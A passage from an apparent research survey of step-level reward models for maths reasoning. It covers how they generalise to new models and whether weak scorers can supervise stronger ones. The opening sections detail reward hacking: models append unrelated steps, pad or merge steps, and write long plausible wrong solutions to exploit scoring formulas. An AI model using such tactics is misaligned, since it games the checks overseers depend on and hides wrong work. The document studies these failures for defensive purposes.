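| 80% overall verdict, 20% step marks divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step |

In an example of the first habit, the problem is to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The right answer is 204. The model answers 2.5, then adds an unrelated step, multiplying a small matrix by −1/2, and receives the full reward of 1.0. Under this reward, accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. The team stopped the habit by requiring exactly one answer and no text after it.

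Under the second formula, the model solved one problem in 19 steps after 80 training updates and in 39 steps after 270. Both solutions were right, but the later one spent its first ten steps on work that had taken two or three. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only about 0.01 to the reward. GRPO can turn that into a strong incentive because it divides the difference between each solution's reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 solutions in a group get the same verdict, their rewards differ only through small differences in the share of correct steps, and the division magnifies them.

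The third formula failed because the scorer marked few steps wrong in long solutions. Almost every step then kept the reward or penalty of the whole solution, and the selection had little effect.

The last formula gives each correct step in a solution of K steps a reward of 1/K, then compares that reward with the average over all steps in the group. For example, a group might contain two flawless solutions, one with ten steps and one with a single step. The ten steps earn 0.1 each and the single step earns 1, so the average over the 11 steps is 0.18. Each of the ten steps falls below that average, so training makes the ten-step solution less likely, although it contains no mistake.

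Habits similar to the exploitation patterns in *ScalePRM* also appear with other scorers, although the paper describes those patterns as unique to scorers that write out verdicts. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that trained models wrote thinking steps without solving the problem, and also gave answers with one step or none. Steps that looked like thinking already earned more than others, and adding up the rewards of later steps widened the gap. The one-step answers came from subtracting an average reward at every step. If the average is 0.3 and two solutions each earn 2 points in total, the one with two steps ends up with 1.4 points and the one with ten steps ends up with −1.

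Other step scorers may not share every weakness of *ScalePRM*'s scorers. If the reward were the lowest step score, appending a problem wouldn't help, because the earlier mistakes would still count. It might help if the reward were the last step's score. Whether a model splits or merges steps depends mostly on the reward formula, so either could happen with any scorer that marks most steps correct.

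Training against a scorer doesn't always end this way. With the format rules in place, *ScalePRM*'s best scorer, which explains each mark before giving it, led to an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a reward for correct final answers. A scorer that gave only the marks and a verdict, and so was closer to a step scorer, led to only 44.1%.

A formula that combines step scores into one reward can favour wrong solutions even if every step score is accurate. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, examined about 84,000 solutions to MMLU-Pro questions, with each step labelled 1 if good and −1 if poor. They summed the step labels and added a reward for a right answer. Under such a sum, a wrong solution with nine good steps and one poor one gets 8 points, while a right solution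 with five good steps gets 5 points for the steps and 1 for the answer, or 6 in total.

Correct solutions with the highest total for their question made up 7.4% of the dataset, and wrong ones with the highest total made up 3.2%. So about 30% of the top-ranked solutions were wrong, though some may belong to questions that had no correct solution to compare. Forbes and colleagues conclude that such a reward encourages long, plausible reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Their evidence concerns only the incentive, because they didn't train a model on these totals. They also don't report how long the top-ranked wrong solutions were.

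### Checking with a second scorer

A model that has learned to exploit one scorer may not get high scores from another. Agrawal, Liu and Huang tested this by scoring two trained models' solutions with both the Qwen scorer, which had supplied rewards in training, and Math-Shepherd, which had not.

| Reward in training | Qwen score | Math-Shepherd score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Qwen step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
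| Final answers, with Qwen step scores only when every sampled answer is wrong | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The two models answered correctly at the same low rate, but the first model's Qwen score was two and a half times as high. The extra score evidently reflects something other than correct answers, and Math-Shepherd doesn't reward it.

The team also takes the second model's higher Math-Shepherd score as a sign of better reasoning. This is harder to accept, since the model was no more accurate and a score of 0.142 is far too high for a model that is right 1.6% of the time. The table also omits the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether training raised or lowered the Math-Shepherd scores. Length could also contribute to the difference in scores. If the team multiplied Math-Shepherd's step scores, as it did with Qwen's, a model that wrote more steps would get a lower product even if each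 step scored the same.

Among the first model's wrong solutions, those with high Qwen scores had more words and steps than those with low scores, and used certain stylistic and structural words more often. The product rule can't explain the extra steps, because it favours short solutions. A 20-step solution needs an average step score of about 0.97 to reach a product of 0.508, so the scorer must have given high scores to nearly every step in these long solutions.

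Training with the Qwen scorer thus led to long, structured solutions in this experiment and to a single empty sentence in the one by Tiwari and colleagues. The empty sentence would also have earned a high reward under the product rule, so the model that learned to write longer solutions had probably just never generated it during training. Different training runs may find different ways to raise the reward.

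### Models that never trained against the scorer

A stronger model that never trained against the scorer might not write in any of these ways, because its style comes from other training. Even a model trained against a different scorer might not benefit from the habits it learned, since the low Math-Shepherd scores in the *VeriGate* experiment suggest that habits learned from one scorer may not earn high scores from another.

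These experiments also largely miss false alarms. When a scorer wrongly gives some way of writing a low score, training makes that writing rarer, so the solutions that researchers examine afterwards mostly show false acceptances. A new model keeps writing in its own way, so it can cause false alarms too, as when the Skywork scorer rejected correct solutions that had recovered from a mistake.

The trained models were also small, and in the tests with the clearest exploitation they almost never found the right answer. Their wrong solutions are therefore weak evidence of how a scorer rates the omissions that strong models tend to make. Best-of-N with a strong model does apply a mild version of the same pressure toward features the scorer rewards.

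Researchers could still use the habits of trained models as a list of features to check. They could count announcements, structural phrases, repeated conclusions and needlessly small steps in a stronger model's solutions. They could then compare the scores of its wrong solutions to the same problems with and without each feature.

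## Which remedies hold up when the writer changes?

Someone whose step-level reward model does badly on a new model's solutions could retrain it on those solutions, train it on solutions from more models from the start, or have it reason in writing before it gives a verdict. Better benchmark results don't prove that any of these remedies helps with a change of writer, since the test solutions may come from the same models as the training data. Tests on solutions from models absent from that data are better evidence.

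Many papers test scorers on unfamiliar writers without presenting the results that way. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, and Qwen and Llama models wrote those in ProcessBench, so evaluating a scorer on ProcessBench after training it only on PRM800K tests it on unfamiliar writers. ProcessBench standardises line breaks, which removes one source of difficulty. A gain on unfamiliar writers could still mean that the scorer has improved on all writers. To check this, researchers would also have to measure the gain on a familiar writer, and they rarely do.

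### Labelling the new model's own solutions

The most direct remedy is to sample solutions from the new model, label their steps and retrain the scorer on them. If the new model is also used to complete the partial solutions, the Monte Carlo labels reflect its ability to finish them rather than an older model's.

This takes a lot of compute for models that write long solutions. Yang and colleagues spent about 23,040 A100 GPU hours (30 days on 32 GPUs) on nearly a million steps, or 83 seconds of GPU time per step. On MATH-500, their Qwen generator's solutions average 13 steps and 5,376 tokens. At eight continuations per step, labelling one such solution takes 104 continuations. If these average half the length of the solution, the completer writes about 280,000 tokens. A language-model judge only has to read the solution and comment on each step.

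Despite the extra work, the scorer trained on the new solutions got only one more problem right in best-of-64 on MATH-500 than one trained on the old Math-Shepherd data. Using a judge's labels on the same new solutions added another 13 problems, so the kind of label mattered more than which model wrote the solutions.

When the team sampled eight candidates for each step and kept the one with the highest score, their main scorer got 75.0% on MATH-500 and the released Skywork scorer got 74.0%. The same two scorers were 6.2 points apart in best-of-64. The smaller gap in search is surprising because the scorer makes many more decisions there, so familiarity with the writer should help most.

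### Updating the scorer while the model trains

PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, makes retraining cheap enough to repeat throughout reinforcement learning. Its scorer is a language model that gives a step a high score if it finds the step more probable than a fixed reference model does:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(s_t \mid q, s_{1:t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid q, s_{1:t-1})}$$

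Training this scorer requires only knowing whether each final answer is right, so it can learn from each new batch of the generating model's solutions and keep up as the model's writing changes.

Updating the scorer avoids the problem of an unseen writer but doesn't make a fixed scorer more robust. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists two fixed scorers of this type, both called EurusPRM, which average 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a scorer trained on PRM800K. These figures don't measure how much updating helps, but they suggest that a fixed scorer of this type isn't ready to use unchanged on another model.

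### Training on more than one writer

The Qwen team mixed solutions from its Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models and kept only those on which Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agreed. The 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on this data averages 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points more than the one trained on PRM800K. It also helped Llama-3.1-8B in the grid of seven scorers.

We can't attribute the improvement to the variety of writers, because the labels and the amount of data also changed. The writers also all belong to one model family, which wrote many of the ProcessBench solutions. Having several writers is evidently not enough, since Skywork's 7-billion-parameter scorer averages only 42.1 even though its training data covers two families, Llama 2 and Qwen2-Math. A fair test would keep the number of labels fixed, draw them from one, two or four models, and score solutions from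 a fifth model.

### Looking up similar questions and steps

Zhu and colleagues built RetrievalPRM to deal with unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar steps separately. Before the scorer grades a step, the system looks up labelled examples and adds them to the scorer's input:

1. A small language model, Sentence-BERT, turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system shortens this list and compares it with the lists for all stored questions.
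2. The most similar questions go at the start of the input, together with their solutions and step labels.
3. The solutions to a somewhat larger group of similar questions form a pool of steps.
4. The system searches this pool for steps that resemble the one to be graded, and places them just before it with their labels.
5. The scorer answers "+" or "−", and the probability of "+" is the score.

With e and e′ for the number lists of two questions or two steps, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

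$$\text{similarity} = \frac{e \cdot e'}{|e|\,|e'|}$$

In the paper's example, the question is how many seconds are in 5.5 minutes. The system finds a similar question about 7.8 minutes, whose solution ends with the wrong product 7.8 × 60 = 46. For the step that converts half a minute to seconds, it finds a correct step that converts 0.3 hours to 18 minutes. Zhu and colleagues search for steps only among similar questions because the same symbol can mean different things in different problems. For example, p might be a prime number in one and a probability in another.

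They trained on PRM800K and tested on ProcessBench, so most of the writers were new to the scorer. Removing each kind of lookup from both training and testing gave these average F1 scores:

| Examples in the input | Average | Omni-MATH only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 50.9 |
| Steps | 63.0 | 56.3 |
| Questions | 65.0 | 54.4 |
| Questions and steps | 65.8 | 57.3 |

Looking up similar questions gives most of the gain. Looking up steps as well adds 0.8 points, almost all of it on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this addition is small because the solutions to similar questions already contain useful steps. Step lookup, the part of the system meant to handle a change of writer, therefore contributes less than question lookup, at least when it is added second.

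The stored examples may be one reason. They come from PRM800K and the Math-Shepherd data, so the closest steps the system can find are always by earlier models. Adding a few hundred labelled solutions by the new model to the store could adapt the system without retraining the scorer, but Zhu and colleagues didn't try this. They also report results by source of problem, not by generating model.

### Labels from a logic checker

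A formal tool can label steps without people or a completer. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called FoVer. Language models solve problems in formal notation, and a program checks each step.

Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A". A model might first conclude B from "A implies B" and A, then conclude C from B and "A implies B". The checker, Z3, looks for a way to make the cited statements true and the conclusion false. It finds none for the first inference, but the second fails when A and B are true and C is false, so that step gets the label 0. C does follow from the premises, but the model cited "A implies B" when it needed "B implies C". For grade-school math word problems, another tool, Isabelle, checks formal proofs of the answers.

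The labels don't depend on which model could have finished the solution, and they require no extra model calls once the solution exists. The team collected 40,000 steps, half of them wrong, from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained the same two models to score steps.

They then tested the scorers on ordinary-language solutions from ProcessBench, measuring the chance that a random correct step scores higher than a random wrong one. This measure needs no cut-off and doesn't change with the share of wrong steps. Training raised it from 67.4% to 77.3% for the Llama scorer and from 75.9% to 85.8% for the Qwen scorer.

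Going from logical symbols to English changes the style more than going from one model's prose to another's, so the result is good evidence that a scorer can improve without training examples in the style it will judge. But both base models could already read English mathematics, and training may mainly have taught them to apply a stricter standard to it.

There is less evidence on how well FoVer works with new writers. In best-of-7 selection on four sets of maths problems, it raised average accuracy from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen, but the same two models had written the training solutions. ProcessBench includes solutions by other models, but there are no separate results for them.

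Kamoi and colleagues warn that formal labels can also make a scorer too strict about steps that are acceptable but not exact. In one solution, a step rounds 245/45 to 5.44. The untrained Llama model scored that step 1.00, and the FoVer version scored it 0.68. The rounding is harmless there, so the FoVer version could wrongly flag many steps from a model that often rounds intermediate results.

### Scorers that write out a check

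A scorer can also write an analysis of a step before its verdict, which gives it a chance to work out what the solution left out.

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for the smallest two-digit prime that isn't an emirp, which the problem defines as a number that gives a prime when its digits are reversed. The solution skips from 19 to 23 and answers 23, but the correct answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. Two plain scorers gave the step 0.99 and 0.86, while R-PRM rechecked 19 and gave it 0.05.

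To train R-PRM, the team had Llama-3.3-70B write analyses of steps from PRM800K and kept those whose verdict matched the human label. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model to write similar analyses. In a second round, they used pairs of the model's own analyses to train it to prefer the one that reached the right verdict. At test time, the model writes ten analyses per step, and the step's score is the average probability of "yes" across them.

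The R-PRM paper reports a ProcessBench score of 65.2 for R-PRM before its second round of training, and 58.5 for a plain scorer trained on the same human labels. But the plain scorer's results on the four problem sources average 56.5, which other papers also report, so R-PRM's lead is 8.7 points, not 6.7. The next table gives averages over the four sources for five scorers built on the same Qwen model.

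| Scorer | Who wrote its training solutions | First error found | Sound solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, PRM800K | GPT-4 | 41.7% | 89.7% | 56.5 |
| RetrievalPRM | GPT-4 | 60.2% | 72.9% | 65.8 |
| R-PRM, first round | GPT-4 | 53.8% | 83.4% | 65.2 |
| R-PRM, second round | GPT-4 | 64.7% | 77.2% | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen models | 62.7% | 88.8% | 73.5 |

RetrievalPRM and R-PRM find many more errors than the plain scorer, but they also reject more sound solutions. The Qwen team's scorer finds about as many errors as they do and rejects hardly any more sound solutions than the plain scorer, though it has the advantage of judging many solutions from its own model family.

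### How much would a better cut-off do?

Part of these gains may come from stricter verdicts rather than better judgement. She et al. found that the plain scorer does better on ProcessBench with a cut-off above the usual 0.5, because it tends to pass wrong steps. They report that on PRMBench, the benchmark with inserted errors, the best cut-off would add 8.2 points to the plain scorer's 58.3, bringing it to 66.5. With the cut-off at 0.5, R-PRM scores 64.9 after the first round and 66.8 after the second.

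On PRMBench, changing the cut-off would help almost as much as the written analyses. The comparison slightly favors the plain scorer, because finding its best cut-off requires the test labels. In practice, someone would have to label a sample of the new model's solutions and use those labels to choose the cut-off. That is still far less work than retraining, so it seems sensible to try first.

The cut-off makes no difference in best-of-N. She and colleagues ran that test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote none of R-PRM's training solutions. On average across six sets of maths problems, a single attempt solved 41.0% and at least one of eight attempts solved 61.4%. R-PRM's picks solved 49.6%, compared with 48.0% for a majority vote and 47.0% for the plain scorer (recalculated, since the printed average is too high). R-PRM recovered 42% of the possible gain over a single attempt, and the plain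 scorer recovered 29%.

In step-by-step search, R-PRM's lead was larger, 49.4% to 43.8%, but three quarters of it came from ten more correct answers on AMC23, a set of only 40 competition problems.

### A familiar writer and an unfamiliar one

GenPRM writes both an analysis and a short program for each step, runs the program, and then gives its verdict. Its training solutions came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues label a step by how much it changes a completer's chance of success:

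$$P_t = \frac{\text{success rate after step } t}{\text{success rate before step } t}$$

GenPRM divides the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate before the step, and counts the step as correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. If the success rate falls from 90% to 30%, the ratio is 0.33 and the step counts as wrong, whereas the usual hard label would still be 1. If a weak completer goes from 20% to 19%, the ratio is 0.95, so the step isn't penalised for the difficulty of the problem. This makes the label less dependent on how good the completer is, although a clever step that the completer can't use will still get a low ratio. Using the ratio raised GenPRM's ProcessBench average from 73.2 to 75.2.

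Writing out the check made a much bigger difference. GenPRM reached 80.5 with eight checks per step, while a version trained on the same 23,000 examples to answer only yes or no averaged 60.0. The yes-or-no version is a weak baseline, because 23,000 examples are few for a scorer that doesn't write out its checks, and because its base model, a distilled DeepSeek reasoner, was trained to reason before answering. The Qwen team's scorer, which also doesn't write out its checks, got 73.5 with about 344,000 examples.

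Zhao and colleagues also ran one of the few tests that include both a familiar and an unfamiliar writer. They gave the generating model GenPRM's criticism of its solution and let it revise. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of maths problems after three rounds.

| Source of the criticism | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (familiar) | Gemma-3-12B (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 42.4 | 48.9 |
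| The generating model itself | 41.4 | 50.8 |
| Distilled DeepSeek model, 7B | 42.7 | 51.7 |
| GenPRM 7B | 47.5 | 55.4 |

GenPRM helped Google's Gemma model at least as much as it helped the model that wrote its training data. Its advantage over the DeepSeek model it was built from was slightly smaller for Gemma (3.7 points) than for the model that wrote the training data (4.8 points). Neither comparison shows a large loss on the new writer, but the results also depend on how well each model uses criticism, not just on GenPRM's accuracy. GenPRM also does well in the paper's best-of-N results for Gemma's solutions.

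### A thousand written checks against 712,000 labels

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of scorer on the same base models, which were also distilled DeepSeek reasoners. ThinkPRM learned from 1,000 written checks of PRM800K solutions, covering about 8,000 step labels, while the plain scorer learned from all 712,000.

None of the generating models in the ThinkPRM tests had written any PRM800K solutions. With Llama-3.2-3B and beam search, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat the plain scorer by about 5 points on MATH-500. The 14-billion-parameter version led by 8 points on physics questions answered by Qwen2.5-32B, and by 4.5 points on programs written by a Qwen coding model. In ordinary best-of-N on MATH-500, with solutions by Qwen2.5-14B, it matched or beat the plain scorer.

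The tests used only 100 MATH-500 problems and 86 physics questions, so ThinkPRM's leads come to five and about seven problems. The tests also can't show that written checks make a scorer less sensitive to the writer, because both scorers were tested only on unfamiliar writers. ThinkPRM's lead was largest on hard problems, which fits the simpler explanation that it is better at judging difficult steps.

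### Where written checks go wrong

A language model is an unreliable checker if it hasn't been trained for the task. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words of the instructions could move its F1 score by 3 to 4 points. Many of its checks contained no verdict that a program could read, because the model solved the problem from scratch, repeated itself or reached its length limit. Training on the 1,000 examples made such failures much less common for most models, but slightly more common for QwQ-32B-Preview, the largest.

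Other weaknesses remain after training. The scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it harder to rank good solutions. A scorer that has marked one step as wrong is also more likely to mark the steps after it as wrong. On a long reasoning trace, this could lead it to reject the steps that correct a mistake.

How researchers select training examples may worsen the problems with long solutions. ThinkPRM and GenPRM both keep a written check only if its verdict on every step agrees with the labels. If each verdict agrees 95% of the time, 77% of checks on five-step solutions survive, but only 21% of those on 30-step solutions. Lee and colleagues found that their own step scorer, which writes critiques, wasn't competitive across 14 subjects, and they blamed this kind of filter. R-PRM selects analyses one step at a time, so its filter doesn't favour short solutions this way.

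Written checks also take far more computation. ThinkPRM typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per solution, and R-PRM writes ten analyses for every step. Kamoi and colleagues note that checking a solution often takes several times as much computation as writing it. In best-of-N, the same computation could instead generate more samples for a majority vote.

### The remedies side by side

A new generating model can change the wording and layout of solutions, the kinds of mistakes they contain, what a Monte Carlo label measures, and the share of solutions that are wrong.

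| Remedy | Change it addresses | Evidence on unseen generating models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling the new model's solutions | All four | Not applicable, since the model is no longer unseen | About 23,040 GPU hours per million Monte Carlo labels on long solutions; less with a judge |
| PRIME | All four, during training | Not applicable; similar fixed scorers do badly on ProcessBench | Constant updates, but no step labels |
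| Several training writers | Wording, kinds of mistake | Good for the Qwen scorers on Llama, but nobody isolated the effect of variety | More solutions to label |
| RetrievalPRM | Wording, unfamiliar questions | ProcessBench, without results by writer; step lookup adds 0.8 points | A lookup and a longer input for each step |
| FoVer | Wording, meaning of the label | Strong for a change of style, weak for a change of writer | Cheap labels, but only for problems in formal notation |
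| Written checks (ThinkPRM, GenPRM, R-PRM) | Kinds of mistake | Gains on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, mostly in small tests | Thousands of tokens per solution |
| Length correction (CoLD) | Wording | Gains of 1.1 to 3.6 points on three models | Retraining |
| Labels that allow for recoveries | Kinds of mistake, in long traces | Five more problems out of 30 than the next best scorer, on one model | A strong judge to label the steps |
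| New cut-off | Share of wrong solutions | Up to 8.2 points on PRMBench, with the best cut-off known in advance | A small labelled sample from the new model |

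## Can a scorer trained on weaker models supervise stronger ones?

People who see step scorers as a safety tool hope to train one on solutions that humans can check, then use it on solutions that humans can't. The testable version of this hope is that a scorer with a fixed cut-off will still catch about the same share of wrong steps, and reject about the same share of right ones, when the problems are harder and a stronger model writes the solutions.

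People already struggle to check steps at olympiad level. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave them reference solutions. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked, almost always because no three of up to five annotators agreed. Checking only the final answer misses many wrong steps on hard problems. Among solutions with the right answer, 51.8% contained a wrong step on Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems, compared with 3.5% on GSM8K's grade-school problems.

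### Labels on easy problems, tests on hard ones

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) makes the strongest case that a scorer trained on weaker models can supervise stronger ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH as problems people can check and levels 4 and 5 as problems they can't. Using only the easy levels, they fine-tuned two sizes of Llemma, an open maths model, to write solutions. They trained scorers on the same levels, starting from the same two base models and using PRM800K's step labels and final-answer labels.

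Their best results came from weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} r_i$$

Suppose seven solutions reach the answer 14 and score 0.3 each, while one reaches the answer 7 and scores 0.9. Weighted voting picks 14 because its scores total 2.1, against 0.9 for 7. Best-of-N picks 7 because that solution has the highest individual score. The table shows accuracy on all levels of MATH-500 with 1,024 solutions per problem.

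| Generator | Scorer | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 37.1% | 42.7% | 36.7% |
| 7B | 34B | 37.1% | 46.3% | 44.3% |
| 34B | 7B | 46.5% | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| 34B | 34B | 46.5% | 52.5% | 46.3% |

In the bottom row, weighted voting raised accuracy on the easy levels from 68.5% to 74.4%. The overall figures imply a rise from 26.4% to about 32% on the hard levels. The scorer therefore helped about as much on the hard levels as on the easy ones, even though it had no labels for problems that hard.

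The third row is closest to supervising a stronger model. Weighting the large generator's votes by the small scorer's scores improved on the majority vote by about four points, but letting the scorer choose alone did 3.5 points worse than the majority vote. Weighted voting limits the damage a poor scorer can do, because giving every solution the same score would reproduce the majority vote.

The writing style hardly changed in this experiment because both generators were trained on the same PRM800K solutions as the scorers. GPT-4, which wrote those solutions, was also a stronger model than Llemma. The scorers were therefore trained on a stronger model's solutions and used to score weaker models, whereas the concern is about scorers trained on weaker models supervising stronger ones.

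Sun and colleagues also used the scorers as a reward in reinforcement learning. With Math-Shepherd labels on easy problems, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 28.8% to 34.0% on MATH-500. Most of the gain was on easy problems. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a gain of about three problems. Rewarding only final answers on easy problems gave 15.3% accuracy on the hard ones.

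### What happened on harder problems

The result on ProcessBench is less favourable. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the two accuracies behind each F1 score. The table compares two scorers built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, and neither had labels for problems beyond MATH.

| Problems | First error found, PRM800K | Sound solutions passed, PRM800K | First error found, Math-Shepherd data | Sound solutions passed, Math-Shepherd data |
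|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1% | 95.3% | 46.4% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 90.1% | 18.9% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8% | 86.1% | 4.0% | 95.0% |

Both scorers still accepted most error-free solutions but caught fewer and fewer errors. Someone tracking only false alarms would barely notice the second scorer's failure. Human labels again held up better than Monte Carlo labels.

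The solutions also change as the problems get harder down the table. Zheng and colleagues left the weakest generating models out of the two olympiad-level sets, and the solutions there are longer, which makes the exact position of an error harder to find. Skywork's scorer, whose F1 fell from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, was also limited to the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K. If that cut-off was too strict for harder problems, the scorer would have flagged steps in correct solutions and, in flawed ones, flagged correct steps before reaching the real error.

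Later work offers some support for easy-to-hard transfer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer trained only on MATH beat Skywork's scorer of the same size on both olympiad-level sets. However, Skywork's scorer was easy to beat, with an F1 of about 19 on each set.

Two studies of models that solve problems, rather than score solutions, disagree about difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training on easy questions often failed to help on much harder ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that most training methods did help on harder instances, but that the gains nearly vanished when the same procedure appeared in another representation. If the same is true of scorers, a change in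 writing style could hurt them more than an increase in difficulty, though FoVer's transfer from logical symbols to English is evidence against this.

### The argument against

The case against the hope has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Step labels come from weaker models' solutions.
2. A scorer trained on them partly follows features that are visible without working through the problem.
3. A stronger model's mistakes show fewer of those features.
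4. The scorer therefore passes more of the stronger model's wrong steps, most of all on problems that people can't check.

"Visible features" has to cover both surface cues, such as length, and real faults, such as contradictions. The editing experiments on length and wording are about surface cues, but the evidence that strong models make fewer obvious mistakes is about real faults. Mentioning only surface cues would conflate the two.

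Step labels are usually for solutions written by weaker models, but they don't have to be. In September 2026, Gan and colleagues still took their step labels from PRM800K, for a scorer built on the much newer Qwen3-4B. The LeanPRM verifier, however, was trained on proofs by Claude Sonnet 5, because a formal checker could label them.

The editing experiments give direct evidence that scores follow visible features, but this evidence is stronger for the older scorers and Skywork's than for the Qwen scorer.

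Zhou and colleagues provide direct evidence that obvious mistakes become rarer as models improve, though they used a language model to count the mistakes. Applying this trend to the strongest models of 2026 is an extrapolation.

The conclusion is well supported for prompted judges, whose catch rates fell steeply even when the problems stayed the same. For step scorers, it is an inference. Their poor results on *Hard2Verify* and on ProcessBench's hardest problems are consistent with it, but in both cases the difficulty of the problems and the generating model changed together. Nobody can directly test the claim about problems that people can't check, because measuring false acceptances requires reliable labels.

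Better training data could also weaken the argument. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a verified chain of reasoning, insert an error at one step and recompute everything after it. They also confirm that the inserted step doesn't follow from the steps before it. In the fraction problem, one could change the denominator from 3x − 7 to 3x + 7 and carry the change through to x = −14. Every later line would be consistent with the mistake, so a scorer couldn't find it by looking for a contradiction further down. Training on such data made scorers better at choosing among eight solutions to logic problems, but the evidence for mathematics is preliminary.

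### Judges as capable as the writer

If weaker scorers miss too much, a strong reasoning model could do the judging. The next table shows ProcessBench accuracy for three prompted reasoning models and the best of the trained scorers that Feng and colleagues compared. Each accuracy is an average over the benchmark's four problem sources.

| Judge | First error found | Sound solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
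| Qwen2.5-Math 72B, step scorer | 71.4% | 86.7% | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.1% | 88.4% | 83.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.5% | 89.7% | 83.7 |
| o1-mini | 81.9% | 95.1% | 87.9 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did better than the trained scorer without training on step labels. QwQ has less than half the scorer's parameters, but it can reason at length before judging. GenPRM also beat the scorer, so a checker can be both trained and allowed to reason.

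Both reasoning models doing the judging are stronger than the twelve models that wrote ProcessBench's solutions, so these results don't show that weak judges can supervise stronger models.

But a judge doesn't always need to be able to solve the problem. Feng and colleagues also had each judge attempt the ProcessBench problems. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| Judge | Correct verdicts, problems it solved | Correct verdicts, problems it failed |
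|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78% | 61% |
| QwQ-32B | 83% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 69% |

DeepSeek-R1 judged more than two thirds of solutions correctly even on problems it had failed to solve. This supports the idea that checking can be easier than solving. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, depended much more on its own ability to solve the problem. Giving it its own solution as a reference raised its F1 from 59.8 to 83.2 on GSM8K, but only from 35.7 to 37.4 on Omni-MATH, where that solution was more often wrong.

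The same paper includes a direct test of a step scorer on stronger models. For each of 78 competition problems, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer chose among 64 solutions by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1, ranking them by their lowest step score. The table shows the results as numbers of problems, converted from percentages.

| Method | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 56 | 57 |
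| Majority vote | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen scorer | 64 | 64 |
| The model judging its own solutions | 66 | 66 |
| At least one solution correct | 73 | 72 |

The scorer did no better than the vote. If it read the full reasoning traces, judging each solution by its lowest step score would also have penalised solutions that recovered from a mistake. Each model gained two problems when it judged its own solutions, too few to establish an advantage.

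On the hardest problems, the models were poor judges even of their own solutions. On one, QwQ produced 64 solutions, three of them right, and accepted 55, of which two were right. DeepSeek-R1 produced 19 right solutions to the same problem and accepted 39 solutions, of which ten were right. Feng and colleagues take DeepSeek-R1's higher precision as a sign of more reliable self-evaluation, but across all the difficult problems they list, each model accepted about a third of its right solutions and a little over a fifth of its wrong ones. The two models distinguished right solutions from wrong ones about equally well, and DeepSeek-R1's precision was higher because a larger share of its solutions were right.

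Using a judge as capable as the writer has advantages, but people lose the independent check that a weaker judge was meant to provide. If they can't check the writer's reasoning, they can't fully check the judge's either, and a model judging its own work may repeat its mistakes. Several weaker judges could supply some independence, but *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that simply pooling their judgments isn't reliable, because judges vary widely in accuracy.

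### When people can check some of the work

Supervision is easier if checking is expensive but still possible. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use two cut-offs on a cheap score. Their system rejects solutions below the lower cut-off, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a stronger check, such as a person. It adjusts the cut-offs as results come in, aiming to keep false acceptances and false rejections within chosen limits.

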